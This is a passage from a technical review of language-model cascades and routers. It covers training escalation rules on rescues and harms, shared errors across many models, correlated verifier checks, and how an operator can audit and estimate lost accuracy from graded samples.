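A predictor can learn to recognise the small model's errors, the rescues, or the difference between rescues and harms, and it ranks inputs differently in each case. In this invented example, there are 100 questions of each kind and the budget covers 100 calls to the large model.

| Kind of question | Cheap model's errors | Rescues | Harms | Net gain from escalating all 100 |
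|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure facts | 60 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Trick questions | 50 | 35 | 20 | 15 |
| Long calculations | 30 | 25 | 2 | 23 |

A rule trained on the small model's errors mostly escalates questions about obscure facts. The large model also gets 50 of the 60 errors there wrong, and the net gain is five correct answers. A rule trained on rescues, where the large model corrects the small model's error, escalates trick questions because its training doesn't count the correct answers that the large model replaces with wrong ones. Its net gain is 15. Only a rule trained on rescues minus these losses escalates the long calculations, for a net gain of 23.

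Signed Rescue Routing (Wang et al., 2026) uses this last target. It trains one predictor for rescues and another for harms, then subtracts the harm estimate from the rescue estimate. Because the estimates are separate, an operator can give harms more weight if replacing a correct answer is especially damaging.

We can prove that this ranking is best by swapping inputs. The cascade's expected accuracy is the small model's accuracy plus the average expected gain from the escalated inputs. Suppose a rule escalates an input with an expected gain of two points but leaves one with an expected gain of ten to the small model. Escalating the second input instead of the first raises expected accuracy without adding a call. Repeating such swaps until none helps leaves the inputs with the largest expected gains escalated. This assumes that every call costs the same. If costs vary, the operator subtracts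 a charge for each input's cost from its expected gain before comparing inputs.

The proof doesn't depend on Wang and colleagues' experiments, whose published numbers are inconsistent. They report that 12.4% of the test inputs are rescues, but also that 69% of the calls were rescues when their method escalated 25% of inputs, which would be 17.3% of all inputs. With a quarter of inputs to escalate, their perfect rule could include every rescue and reach 74.2% accuracy, but they report 71.1%. Their method's reported advantage over other methods therefore can't count as evidence.

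### Language-model cascades trained on rescues

Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) had already used rescues as the target in *Language Model Cascades*. They tested the method on FLAN-T5, a family of Google language models that is now several generations old, and mainly studied how to measure confidence in an answer of many words. Adding up the log probabilities of the words makes long answers look doubtful, while averaging them can make short answers look too doubtful. Either calculation can also hide one very uncertain word, such as a name, among many predictable ones.

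Gupta and colleagues instead trained a small neural network to recognise rescues from several points in the distribution of word probabilities, such as the lowest and the median. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the learned rule's average accuracy across escalation rates was 10.4% higher than that of random escalation. Summing did 2.6% worse than random and averaging 0.3% worse. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, the learned rule did 15.5% better than random, summing 13.1% worse and averaging 3.6% better. The learned rule was the most consistent, though simpler scores matched or slightly beat it on several other datasets. It differs from those scores in both the information it uses and what it targets, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of training on rescues.

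The same paper also ran only the first part of the larger model and added the resulting internal values to the predictor's inputs. This brought further gains, especially on classification tasks, but it requires some extra computation on every input and access to the larger model's internals.

Warren and Dras (2025), in *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, looked for a way to get information about the fallback with less computation. They trained an 86-million-parameter model to read a question and predict how reliable the fallback would be on it. The cascade escalated from the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, released in 2023, to the 70-billion-parameter version. They then trained a final predictor to recognise rescues from the 86-million-parameter model's estimate and readings from the 13-billion-parameter model's internal layers.

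The table gives accuracy averaged over all escalation rates. The last column replaces the prediction with the fallback's real confidence, which a working cascade wouldn't have.

| Questions | Random | Cheap model's top probability | Cheap model's internal layers | Two-way method | Two-way with real fallback confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no (BoolQ) | 76.4% | 77.6% | 78.9% | 78.4% | 78.3% |
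| Easier science (ARC-Easy) | 82.5% | 87.1% | 87.5% | 87.7% | 87.7% |
| Harder science (ARC-Challenge) | 67.7% | 70.8% | 71.6% | 72.2% | 72.2% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 52.9% | 54.1% | 54.4% | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| Common sense (CSQA) | 46.5% | 50.3% | 51.9% | 51.7% | 52.8% |

The two-way method beat the ordinary confidence score on all five sets. Predicting the fallback's reliability accounts for only part of that improvement, since adding this prediction to the internal-layer readings changed average accuracy by between −0.5 and +1.0 points. The prediction helped most on MMLU, where the small model predicted the fallback's correctness from the question alone with an AUROC of 0.72. There, the two-way method escalated 12.5% of questions to match the accuracy that ordinary confidence reached by escalating 20%, which cut total computation by 19.5%.

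Warren and Dras's largest saving, 42.5%, came from BoolQ. They describe it as a reduction in escalated inputs in their introduction, but as a reduction in cost in their results. Escalations fell further, from 40% of questions to 15.1%. The saving still isn't a good argument for predicting the fallback's reliability, because the internal-layer readings alone had higher average accuracy on BoolQ.

### The same information, trained on correctness and on benefit

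Bouchard trained two versions of each rule on the same information. One was trained to predict whether the small model was right, and the other to predict the benefit of escalation, meaning rescue minus harm. He made this comparison once with five scores computed from the small model's word probabilities, and once with an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the content of a text) of the question and the small model's answer.

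The table gives each two-model cascade's average gain, in percentage points, over the best single model that fits the budget, across many budgets. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems. The second column shows the gain from the best of the five probability scores used without any training.

| Benchmark | Best untrained score | Probability scores, correctness | Probability scores, benefit | Embeddings, correctness | Embeddings, benefit |
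|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 6.50 | 6.61 | 6.62 | 5.27 | 7.20 |
| LiveCodeBench | 7.09 | 5.98 | 6.48 | 4.65 | 7.32 |
| MATH | 2.81 | 2.44 | 3.02 | 2.13 | 3.46 |
| SimpleQA | 8.22 | 7.45 | 7.79 | 6.18 | 7.60 |
| MMLU | 3.93 | 3.90 | 3.89 | 2.33 | 2.30 |

With embeddings, training on benefit raised the gain by 1.3 to 2.7 points on four benchmarks and made no difference on MMLU. With probability scores, it changed the gain by at most 0.6 points. This is probably because word probabilities mostly reflect how unsure the small model is, and it may be equally unsure about an input the large model would get right and one that both models get wrong. An embedding also carries information about the question's topic, so a rule can learn which topics the large model handles well.

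That explanation doesn't cover MMLU, whose questions come from many subjects. Its multiple-choice format may be part of the reason, since no feature of a question can predict the rescues and harms that come from lucky guesses.

Much of the improvement also reflects a weak baseline, since embeddings trained on correctness did worse than most untrained scores. Compared with the best untrained score, embeddings trained on benefit gained 0.7 points on TriviaQA, 0.65 on MATH and 0.2 on LiveCodeBench, but lost 0.6 on SimpleQA and 1.6 on MMLU. This comparison favors the untrained scores, because the best of the five was chosen using the test results. The benefit and correctness versions also used different forms of regression, so the training target may not explain the whole difference between them.

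### Routers that captured almost none of the available gain

Chen got a more discouraging result with routers, which see only the question. Chen tested four routers on the mix of easy benchmarks and measured how much of the available gain each one captured. That gain is the 4.4 points between the best single model and a perfect choice among all 15 models.

| Router | Share of the available gain |
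|---|---|
| Simple classifier using the question's words and subject area | 9% |
| Stronger classifier predicting whether each model would be right | −9% |
| Classifier predicting the best model directly | −127% |
| GPT-5-mini, given a summary of each model's strengths | 0% |

The 9% amounts to half a percentage point of accuracy, and its confidence interval runs from −67% to 50%. GPT-5-mini captured nothing because it always chose the model that was best overall. Chen concludes that when strong models disagree, the question alone contains little information about which one will be right.

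The routers also had few useful examples to learn from. The mix contains 480 questions, and the best model got about 37 of them wrong. Every model failed on 16 of those, leaving about 21 questions on which any router could have improved on the best model. That is too few to tell whether there is no signal to learn or whether learning it takes more data.

Bouchard's positive results are compatible with Chen's. His rules use the cheap model's answer as well as the question, and they choose between two models instead of 15. He also compares them with the best model within the budget, which is easier to beat than Chen's baseline, the best model at any price. Together, the two studies suggest that a learned rule can help an operator who can't afford to send every input to the fallback model, but is much less likely to beat the strongest model available.

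### What to do with inputs that neither model can answer

A better rule can avoid wasted calls and harms, but it cannot correct joint errors. In the earlier worked example, a perfect rule would escalate only the 220 rescues, which would save 180 calls and add 49 right answers. The 80 joint errors would remain. Chen proves that the same limit applies to any method that returns one of its models' own answers.

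Avoiding errors that both models make requires an option other than their two answers, and the simplest is to give no answer. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* gives the small model two confidence thresholds. The model answers above the higher threshold, escalates between the two, and abstains below the lower one. An ordinary cascade would escalate the least confident inputs, but here the small model abstains on them because the large model is expected to abstain too.

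The paper illustrates the saving with a fallback model that abstains on 30% of queries and costs ten times as much as the cheap model. If the cheap model abstains early on a fifth of those queries, and the fallback would also have made four in five of the cheap model's early abstentions, the cascade stops 7.5% of all queries early. This cuts total cost by 6.75% and raises the abstention rate from 30% to 31.5%.

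The full tests covered 16 pairs of models on six benchmarks. They compared early abstention with a cascade in which only the fallback could abstain. The measure was a single loss that combined errors, cost and abstentions, weighted by how much a user wants to avoid each. Early abstention reduced this loss by 2.2% on average. The results ranged from a 7.3% reduction on XSum, a news-summarising task, to a 2.0% increase on TriviaQA. The benefit was largest for users who cared about cost and didn't mind unanswered queries. Some of the fall in errors came from answering fewer queries. On XSum, the error rate fell by 14.6% while the share of unanswered queries rose by 11 percentage points.

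In many applications, someone still has to deal with the unanswered input. The operator can refer it to a person, which adds a third option to the optimal rule. In the invented example below, a mistake costs 300 units, a call to the fallback costs 10, and a referral costs 100 to a person who is right 95% of the time. The last three columns give the expected cost of each choice after the cheap model has answered, including the cost of possible mistakes.

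| Question | Cheap model right | Fallback right | Keep | Escalate | Refer to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 96% | 98% | 12 | 16 | 115 |
| Medium | 50% | 90% | 150 | 40 | 115 |
| Hard | 10% | 15% | 270 | 265 | 115 |

The cheapest choice is to keep the easy question, escalate the medium one and refer the hard one. A score trained on rescue minus harm wouldn't be enough to make these choices. The fallback's advantage is two points on the easy question and five on the hard one, so the two would get similar scores even though only the hard one needs a person. The operator also needs to estimate the chance that both models are wrong. The graded pairs used to train the escalation rule already show which inputs were joint errors, so they can serve as examples for this estimate.

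Neither abstention nor referral will catch errors that the small model makes with high confidence, such as those the judges shared in the rubric study. A cascade that relies on that confidence would return those answers without escalating them. A predictor trained on joint errors could catch some of these errors if they share a recognisable topic or format.

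## Does a longer chain of models or checks get past shared errors?

If the fallback can't correct an error, an operator might add a third model to the chain, or add checks that an answer must pass before it goes out. Shared errors limit both approaches because a later stage mostly receives inputs that were difficult for the earlier stages or whose errors they failed to catch, and related models are most likely to fail on those inputs too.

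### Chains of up to five models

Bouchard measured how accurate a cascade could be at a given budget when limited to at most one, two, three, four or five models. The pool had eight models, most of them released in 2024, and the benchmarks were MMLU, TriviaQA, MATH, SimpleQA and LiveCodeBench. He repeated the comparison with the nine confidence scores described earlier, five untrained and four trained.

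For each limit, Bouchard used half of the questions to try every selection of models, in order of cost, with every possible set of thresholds. He then fixed the best cascade for each of 500 budgets and measured its accuracy on the other half. He averaged the results over 50 random splits.

Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model within the budget, depending on the benchmark and score. Longer chains added very little. Accuracy didn't improve in 118 of 135 comparisons with the two-model limit, which covered five benchmarks, nine scores and three higher limits. The largest gain was 0.43 points, when a third model was allowed on TriviaQA. The largest loss was 4.49 points, when the search could use up to five models on SimpleQA.

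A search that allows up to three models can still choose a cascade of one or two, so raising the limit can't reduce accuracy on the questions used in the search. It can reduce accuracy on new questions, because a search over more combinations is more likely to overfit its sample. With one of the word-probability scores, the search chose three-model cascades at 8% to 89% of budgets, depending on the benchmark, but at most 7.5% of test questions reached the third model.

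Overfitting doesn't explain the whole result. Bouchard also searched and measured on the same questions, which removes any penalty for overfitting. Even then, a third model added at most 0.9 points at any budget. It added more than half a point at about a third of the budgets on TriviaQA, but at fewer than 1% of the budgets on each of the other benchmarks.

Poorly placed thresholds can't be the cause either, since the search tried them all. Bouchard also proved that, at the best thresholds, a little extra spending normally adds the same accuracy at every threshold. Suppose that raising the first threshold slightly adds two right answers for 40 units of cost, while raising the second adds one for 100. The operator should raise the first threshold and lower the second until both add the same number of right answers per unit. The cost of raising the first threshold has to include any calls to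 later models that the newly escalated inputs trigger.

The prices of the models in the middle of the chain made little difference. When Bouchard replaced those prices with nine artificial patterns, allowing a third model lowered accuracy by 0.01 to 0.17 points on four benchmarks. TriviaQA was again the exception, with a gain under every pattern.

### What a third model needs from the confidence score

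Bouchard used the artificial scores from his two-model experiment to find out when a third model would help. For each model and question, the score is

score = a × [(1 − w) × correctness − w × difficulty] + noise

Difficulty is again the share of the other seven models that got the question wrong. Bouchard put difficulty and correctness on a common scale before combining them. The number a sets the strength of the signal relative to the noise, and therefore the score's AUROC. The weight w sets how much of the signal comes from difficulty. No working cascade could use this score, because calculating it requires the correct answers.

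He first set w to 0, so the signal in each score came only from whether its own model was correct. At an AUROC of 0.5 or 0.6, allowing a third model lowered accuracy on every benchmark. At 0.9, it raised accuracy on every benchmark except LiveCodeBench, and those four also improved in all five repeats with new random noise. At 0.8, only MMLU improved in every repeat. The real confidence scores in his two-model cascades had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.80 for the first model's answers, so most were probably too weak for a third model to help, even without shared difficulty.

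Bouchard then increased w while adjusting a to keep the AUROC at 0.9. The weight could reach only 0.70 to 0.87, depending on the benchmark, because difficulty alone doesn't predict an individual model's errors that well. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from allowing a third model. The last two columns show how well the first model's score predicts whether the later models' answer is right.

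| Benchmark | Gain, correctness only | Gain, w = 0.5 | Gain, highest w | AUROC for later answer, correctness only | AUROC for later answer, highest w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.81 | +0.20 | −0.15 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| TriviaQA | +1.07 | +0.03 | −0.04 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| MATH | +0.44 | −0.11 | −0.05 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| SimpleQA | +0.57 | −0.21 | −0.08 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| LiveCodeBench | −0.07 | −0.07 | −0.03 | 0.64 | 0.89 |

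The benefit disappears even though the score detects the first model's errors just as well. This is partly because, as in a two-model cascade, a score that tracks difficulty escalates many questions that the later models also get wrong.

A longer chain has another problem at its second threshold. The second model receives only questions that got low scores from the first. If both scores track difficulty, these questions are all hard, so the second model's score varies less among them and separates right answers from wrong ones less well. On MMLU, the second score had an AUROC of about 0.9 over all questions, but only 0.79 among the questions that reached the second model when w was at its highest.

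The simulation can't separate these two effects, because raising w also changed the correlation between different models' scores. The results with difficulty added also come from a single random draw. The losses in the highest-w column are small partly because the search chose three-model chains less often, so the third model could do harm at fewer budgets.

### Inputs that every model gets wrong

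A perfect score would still leave the inputs on which the whole chain fails. Chen represents these with a simple common-failure model. A share π of inputs defeats every model, and on the rest each model errs independently with probability q. The joint error rate of m models is then

joint error rate = π + (1 − π) × q^m

The second term shrinks quickly as m grows, but the first doesn't change. Suppose that every model errs on the same 5% of inputs and that each model errs on 20% of the others. Each model's overall error rate is then 5% + 0.95 × 20%, or 24%. The table compares this pool with one whose models also have a 24% error rate but err independently.

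| Models | Joint errors per 1,000 inputs | Accuracy of a perfect choice | Joint errors if all errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 76.0% | 240 |
| 2 | 88 | 91.2% | 58 |
| 3 | 58 | 94.2% | 14 |
| 4 | 52 | 94.8% | 3 |
| 5 | 50 | 95.0% | 1 |

The second model removes 152 joint errors per 1,000 inputs, the third about 30, the fourth 6 and the fifth 1. No further model of this kind can remove the remaining 50. These figures assume that the cascade picks a correct answer whenever any model gives one, so a real cascade would gain less from each added model.

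The error correlation between any two models in this example is only 0.17, while Chen's pools of real models averaged 0.25 to 0.53, depending on the benchmark. An operator who looked only at pairs might expect a large pool to work well. Chen proves that even exact pairwise figures can't determine the joint error rate of three or more models. In this example, adapted from the proof, two pools of three models answer four questions.

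| Question | Models that err in pool A | Models that err in pool B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | all three |
| 2 | first and second | first |
| 3 | first and third | second |
| 4 | second and third | third |

In both pools, every model errs on two questions and every pair shares exactly one error, so all the pairwise correlations are the same. But every question in pool A is answered correctly by at least one model, while all three models in pool B fail on the first question. To learn how often a whole pool fails, an operator has to count those failures directly.

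### Chen's 67 models on MATH-500

Chen found that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems in MATH-500, a joint error rate of 5.2%.

To test whether all 67 models fail together more often than the overlap between pairs would suggest, Chen calculated a prediction from the pairs. The calculation assumes that each model has a hidden level of performance on each problem, made up of a part common to all the models and a part of its own, and that the model errs when this level falls below a cutoff. An average correlation of 0.78 between the models' hidden levels reproduces how often pairs fail together. With that correlation, all 67 models should fail on 2.1% of problems, or about seven. The observed rate is about 2.5 times the predicted rate, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.7 to 3.4.

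For two models the ratio is 1, because the calculation is fitted to pairs. Chen drew random groups of increasing size from the pool, and the ratio rose steadily to 2.5 for all 67 models. The common-failure model explains this rise. As the group grows, the prediction from pairs falls towards zero, but the true joint error rate can't fall below the share of inputs that every model would get wrong.

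When Chen fitted a separate correlation for each pair of models, the prediction rose only to 2.3%, so the gap doesn't come from using one average correlation for the whole pool.

The calculation requires the correlation between hidden levels of performance, not the ordinary error correlation. The error correlation is lower, averaging 0.53 here, because reducing a level of performance to right or wrong discards information. Using 0.53 in the formula predicts a joint error rate of 0.16%, which makes the observed rate look 32 times too high. An early version of Chen's analysis contained this mistake.

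The excess is only about ten problems, and faulty answer keys could produce it. If the keys were wrong for ten of the 17 problems, there would be no excess. The count of 17 also depends on the pool of models tested. Chen left out models built purely for extended reasoning, which tend to be stronger at mathematics and might solve some of these problems.

Two other tests gave similar results. On a harder set of competition problems, all 67 models failed on 13 of 298 (4.4%), 8.3 times the rate predicted from pairs of models. This ratio is larger than on MATH-500 because the predicted rate is lower; the joint error rate is also slightly lower. With the same hidden correlation of 0.78, the ratio would be 3.3. On the 63 programming problems that 18 models attempted, the ratio was 3.1, based on only five joint errors.

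Every model in the MATH-500 pool gets some of the same problems wrong, so no chain drawn from the pool can exceed 94.8% accuracy. The best single model reached 83.6%, so choosing perfectly among the models would still have gained 11.2 points. To capture much of that gain, a chain needs scores that can be used to identify which model is right. Bouchard's results suggest that ordinary confidence scores rarely do this well enough to justify a third model.

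### Repeated checks on the same answer

Some pipelines add checks instead of more models that answer. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyses a design in which one model writes an answer, further model calls check it, and the pipeline returns the answer only if it passes every check.

If the checks erred independently, a few would catch nearly all wrong answers. For example, if each check accepted 30% of wrong answers, two would let through 9% and five would let through 0.24%.

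Han drops the assumption of independence by giving each wrong answer its own chance of passing a check. A slip in arithmetic might rarely pass, while a misconception that the checking model shares might pass nearly every time. Han's correlation parameter is the correlation between two checks' verdicts on the same wrong answer:

correlation = variance of the chance of passing / [average chance × (1 − average chance)]

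It is 0 when every wrong answer is equally likely to pass. It is 1 when each wrong answer either always passes or never does, in which case a second check adds nothing.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 wrong answers, of which half have a 10% chance of passing any check and half have a 50% chance. The average is 30%, the variance is 0.04, and the correlation is 0.04 / 0.21, or 0.19. The first check accepts 50 of the easily caught errors and 250 of the others. Most of the 300 errors that reach the second check are therefore hard to catch, and it accepts 130 of them, or 43%. Each further check gets a harder set of errors, much as a fallback model gets harder inputs when a cascade escalates them.

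The next table uses Han's example, in which the correlation is 0.3, half of the original answers are right, and the checks accept every right answer. Reliability is the share of returned answers that are right.

| Checks | Wrong answers left per 1,000, independent | Wrong answers left per 1,000, correlated | Reliability, independent | Reliability, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
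| 2 | 90 | 153 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 27 | 95 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 2.4 | 49 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 0.006 | 18 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

The first check catches 70% of the wrong answers that reach it, but the fifth catches only 26%. An operator who assumed the checks were independent would underestimate the error rate after five checks by a factor of 20. In a long correlated chain with these settings, doubling the number of checks removes only about two thirds of the remaining wrong answers, whereas doubling the number of independent checks would square the fraction left.

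In that example, reliability still slowly approaches 100%. It is capped below 100% when some wrong answers pass every possible check of this kind. If half of the original answers are right and 10% of the wrong ones always pass, at least 50 wrong answers get through for every 500 right ones, so reliability can't exceed 90.9%, however many checks there are. These wrong answers have the same effect as the inputs in Chen's model that every model gets wrong.

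### Checks that reject right answers

Real checks also reject some right answers, so adding more checks can make the pipeline less reliable. In another of Han's examples, the average check accepts 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so a single check helps. Reliability rises from 50% to 78.7% after five checks, then falls to 62.3% after 20. Only about 18% of right answers pass all of the first five checks.

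The decline begins when the surviving wrong answers are more likely to pass the next check than the surviving right ones. This happens in the example because a small group of wrong answers nearly always passes, while few right answers are that likely to pass. A check's average acceptance rates don't reveal this because they cover all answers, not just those that have survived several checks.

If the pipeline generates a new answer after each rejection, rejecting right answers also adds calls. The new answers don't prevent the decline in this example, because they have to pass the same checks.

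### Evidence for the theory of correlated checks

Han has tested the theory only on simulated data. In one test, Han fitted it to eight verdicts on each simulated wrong answer and predicted a reliability of 95.4% after five checks. The true figure was 95.3%. The simulation assumed, as the theory does, that every check has the same chance of accepting a given wrong answer. The close match shows that the fitting method works when this assumption holds, but not that the assumption holds for real models. It is most plausible for repeated calls to one model. A check that uses an unrelated model or runs code may catch errors that other checks always accept.

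Evidence from real models is less direct. Han cites Ken Tsui's tests of 14 open models, which missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors when checking their own work but caught the same errors when someone else presented them. This supports the idea of shared blind spots, but the tests didn't measure how reliability changes as an operator adds checks.

Testing that would require repeated verdicts on real wrong answers. These answers should come from the model whose work the checks will judge, because another model's errors might not reveal the blind spots that the judged model shares with the checker. Two verdicts per answer are enough to estimate the correlation, but the ceiling is much harder to measure. Han compared a simulation in which 10% of wrong answers always passed with one in which that 10% passed 97% of the time. The ceiling is 91% in the first and 100% in the second, yet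 the two looked almost the same with five verdicts per answer. The difference became clear only with 50.

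## How can an operator estimate the loss from graded answers?

An operator can estimate a two-model cascade's lost gain from one sample of graded inputs if both models answer every input. The extra work is running the fallback model on inputs the cascade would not normally escalate, and grading the answers.

### The procedure

1. Choose the escalation threshold using other inputs, and don't change it afterwards.
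2. Draw a random sample of the inputs that users actually send.
3. Run both models on every sampled input, including those the cascade would keep, and save the full text of the answers.
4. Grade each answer against a reference that doesn't depend on either model.
5. Record each input as both right, a rescue, a harm or a joint error, and mark whether the cheap model's confidence score falls below the threshold.
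6. Calculate the fallback's error rate on the escalated inputs and on the kept inputs, and use the two rates to find the lost gain.

The first step avoids the inflated results that come from oracle thresholds like those in the rubric study. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* goes further by dividing the graded data into three separate parts, one to set the thresholds, one to choose among the candidate settings, and one to check whether each stage's errors stay within a budget. If any stage fails the check, the operator switches to a backup policy chosen in advance. If future inputs resemble the graded ones, the whole procedure accepts wrong answers, on average, no more often than the total budget allows. In the paper's main comparison, the budget allowed wrong accepted answers on 45% of all inputs, so the check was a weak requirement.

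### Intervals for the error rate and the lost gain

Suppose the 1,000 questions in the earlier worked example are such a sample. The fallback gets 69 of the 400 escalated questions wrong (17.25%) and 31 of the 600 kept questions (5.2%). Its error rate on all questions is the average of these two rates, weighted by the share of questions in each group, so the formula for the lost gain becomes

lost gain = d × (1 − d) × (error rate on escalated inputs − error rate on kept inputs)

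Here that is 0.4 × 0.6 × 12.1 points, or 2.9 points, as before.

Another sample of 1,000 questions would give slightly different counts. The Clopper-Pearson interval gives the range of true error rates compatible with an observed count. For 69 errors in 400 escalated questions, the 95% interval runs from 13.7% to 21.3%. If the true rate were 13.7%, 400 questions would produce 69 or more errors only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 21.3%, they would produce 69 or fewer equally rarely.

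The usual textbook interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, is nearly the same at 13.5% to 21.0%. The choice of interval matters more when errors are rare. On the multiple-choice version of GPQA, Chen found no question among 130 that all 52 models got wrong. For that count of zero, the textbook interval runs from 0% to 0%, while the Clopper-Pearson interval extends to about 3%.

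The lost gain depends on both error rates, so its standard error combines the uncertainty in each:

standard error = d × (1 − d) × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ is the error rate among the n₁ escalated inputs, and p₂ is the rate among the n₂ kept ones. In the example the standard error is 0.5 points, so the 95% interval for the lost gain is about 1.9 to 3.9 points. Subtracting a fixed 10% from each end of the first interval and multiplying by 0.4 would give 1.5 to 4.5 points. That range is too wide because the 69 errors also count toward the 10%, so the two figures rise and fall together.

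An operator can get a similar interval without a formula by bootstrapping. A program draws 1,000 inputs from the sample at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the lost gain. It repeats this a few thousand times and reports the range of the middle 95% of the results. Chen estimated that a perfect choice among 15 models would gain 4.4 points on the easy mix of benchmarks, and used 2,000 resamples to get an interval of 2.7 to 6.2 points.

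Both methods assume that the inputs are independent. If many of them come from the same conversation or document, the program should draw whole conversations or documents instead of single inputs. Otherwise the interval will usually be too narrow.

### How many inputs to grade

To detect a loss, the sample must be large enough that the interval is likely to exclude zero. For an 80% chance of this with a 95% interval, the approximate number of inputs is

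n = (2.8 × s / loss)²

where s is the standard deviation, over single inputs, of (D − d) × (E_L − e_L). An operator can estimate s from a small pilot sample. It is about 0.16 for a cascade like the one in the example, which escalates 40% of inputs to a fallback with a 10% error rate.

| True lost gain | Graded inputs needed to detect it | Margin of error with that sample |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 220 | ± 2.1 points |
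| 2 points | 480 | ± 1.4 points |
| 1 point | 1,800 | ± 0.7 points |

A sample of 220 would contain about 15 fallback errors among 88 escalated inputs and 7 among 132 kept ones. That is usually enough to show that a loss exists, but not to tell a loss of one point from a loss of five. Measuring a three-point loss to within one point takes about 1,000 inputs.

### Why production logs are not enough

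A working cascade already logs many of the answers this procedure needs. Grading the logged answers to the same 1,000 questions would give the operator the small model's accuracy (70%), the cascade's accuracy (87.1%) and the gain from escalation (17.1 points). It would also show the 176 rescues and five harms among the escalated questions.

The logs don't include the fallback's answers to the 600 kept questions. The operator therefore can't see the 44 errors that the fallback would have corrected or the 15 harms that the cascade avoided by not escalating, and can't calculate the fallback's general error rate or the lost gain. The logs would be the same whether the fallback would have got all 600 questions right, which would make the lost gain 4.1 points, or about 104 of them wrong, which would make it zero.

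The operator has to send a small random share of kept inputs to the fallback as an audit, because the fallback's published benchmark score comes from a different mix of questions. Users should still receive the cheap model's answers, so that the audit doesn't change the cascade it measures.

The audits can be cheap. Suppose a cascade handles 100,000 inputs a month and keeps 60,000 of them. At the earlier prices of one unit per call to the cheap model and ten per call to the fallback, the cascade costs 500,000 units a month. Auditing 1% of the kept inputs takes 600 more fallback calls, which adds 6,000 units, or 1.2%. Grading the answers may well cost more than producing them.

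The operator can grade a larger share of the escalated inputs than of the kept ones. This helps because the fallback's error rate is closer to 50% on escalated inputs, which makes it harder to estimate. In the example, the best split of 1,000 gradings is about 630 escalated inputs and 370 kept ones. This split makes the interval for the lost gain about 10% narrower than the natural split of 400 and 600 does, and it needs fewer extra fallback calls.

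Every kept input must have some chance of an audit, including those where the small model is most confident. User complaints are a poor way to choose inputs, because people complain only about errors they notice. An operator can audit low-confidence inputs more often, but must weight the results to account for this. If the operator audits 10% of one group and 1% of another, each audited input represents 10 inputs in the first group and 100 in the second.

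### Mistakes in grading software

Grading errors can easily be larger than the loss the operator wants to measure. The early version of Chen's grader that misread long-winded responses took the first letter it found as the answer, and it misjudged Llama 4 Maverick by 26 points. If that model came first in a cascade, at least 260 of every 1,000 inputs would have the wrong grade, while the lost gain in the worked example comes from only 29 inputs.

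Chen had saved the models' full responses, so he could correct the grades without rerunning any model. Missing answers can cause similar problems. In the free-response test on GPQA, some reasoning models reached their output limit before writing an answer. Chen reran them with a limit of 8,192 tokens (words or word fragments), and then 16,384, instead of counting the blanks as errors.

An operator should read some of the answers behind each of the four outcomes before relying on the counts. Harms and joint errors need the most attention because they are often few, and wrong answer keys add to both.

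### Chen's ceiling test

The same graded sample can show whether better escalation could make the pair noticeably more accurate than its best model. Chen's test turns the limit set by joint errors into a bound on the possible gain. It takes the lower Clopper-Pearson limit for the joint error rate, which gives the most optimistic ceiling that the data reasonably allow:

largest plausible gain = 1 − lower limit of joint error rate − accuracy of the best model

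In the worked example, both models are wrong on 80 of 1,000 questions. The one-sided 95% lower limit on the rate of shared errors is 6.6%, so no way of choosing between the two answers is likely to exceed 93.4% accuracy. If the fallback's true accuracy is 90%, the largest plausible gain over it is 3.4 points, which is worth at most about ten units per input to an operator who would pay 300 units to avoid an error. A new router that adds more than this to the cost of using the fallback alone can't pay for itself.

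This calculation treats the best model's accuracy as known. When that accuracy is estimated from a sample, a cautious bound on the gain needs its lower confidence limit. The upper limit, suggested in Chen's proof, would make the bound too small.

With two models, the harm rate is simpler to use, and it is the most that any rule can gain over the fallback. The example has 20 harms in 1,000 questions, which gives a one-sided upper limit of 2.9%. This limit is tighter than 3.4 points and already accounts for uncertainty in the fallback's accuracy.

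The test is most informative when the best model is close to the ceiling. On Chen's easy mix, all 15 models failed on 16 of 480 questions, and the lower end of the 95% interval for that failure rate was 1.9%. The best model scored 92.3%, so the largest plausible gain over it is 5.8 points. On MATH-500, the corresponding figure for 67 models is 13.4 points, which rules out very little. Practical rules may be unable to achieve a large possible gain, and a cascade meant to save money may still be worthwhile when the possible gain is small.

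The test needs labels, because counting joint errors requires knowing which answers are wrong. Chen at one point calls it "labels-free" and gives its price as $0, though the paper's abstract correctly specifies a "graded, held-out query set". The $0 price applies only to someone who already has the graded answers.

### Reading error correlations correctly

An operator may be tempted to summarise the four outcomes in a single error correlation. The worked example has a correlation of 0.36, which sounds moderate on a scale that ends at 1. But the two models have different error rates, so their correlation can't reach 1. When the fallback errs less often than the cheap model, the highest possible value is

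maximum correlation = √[e_L(1 − e_S) / (e_S(1 − e_L))]

For error rates of 30% and 10%, the maximum correlation is 0.51. The pair would reach it if the cheap model also erred on every input the fallback gets wrong. In the example, it errs on 80 of those 100 inputs. If the cheap model erred on half of all inputs, the maximum would fall to 0.33. Switching to a worse cheap model can therefore lower the correlation even when the new model shares all of the fallback's errors.

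A second source of confusion is that published papers use two kinds of correlation. The one above compares the right-or-wrong records directly. The other, the tetrachoric correlation, is between the hidden levels of performance that Chen used to predict joint failures on MATH-500. It is about 0.68 for the worked example.

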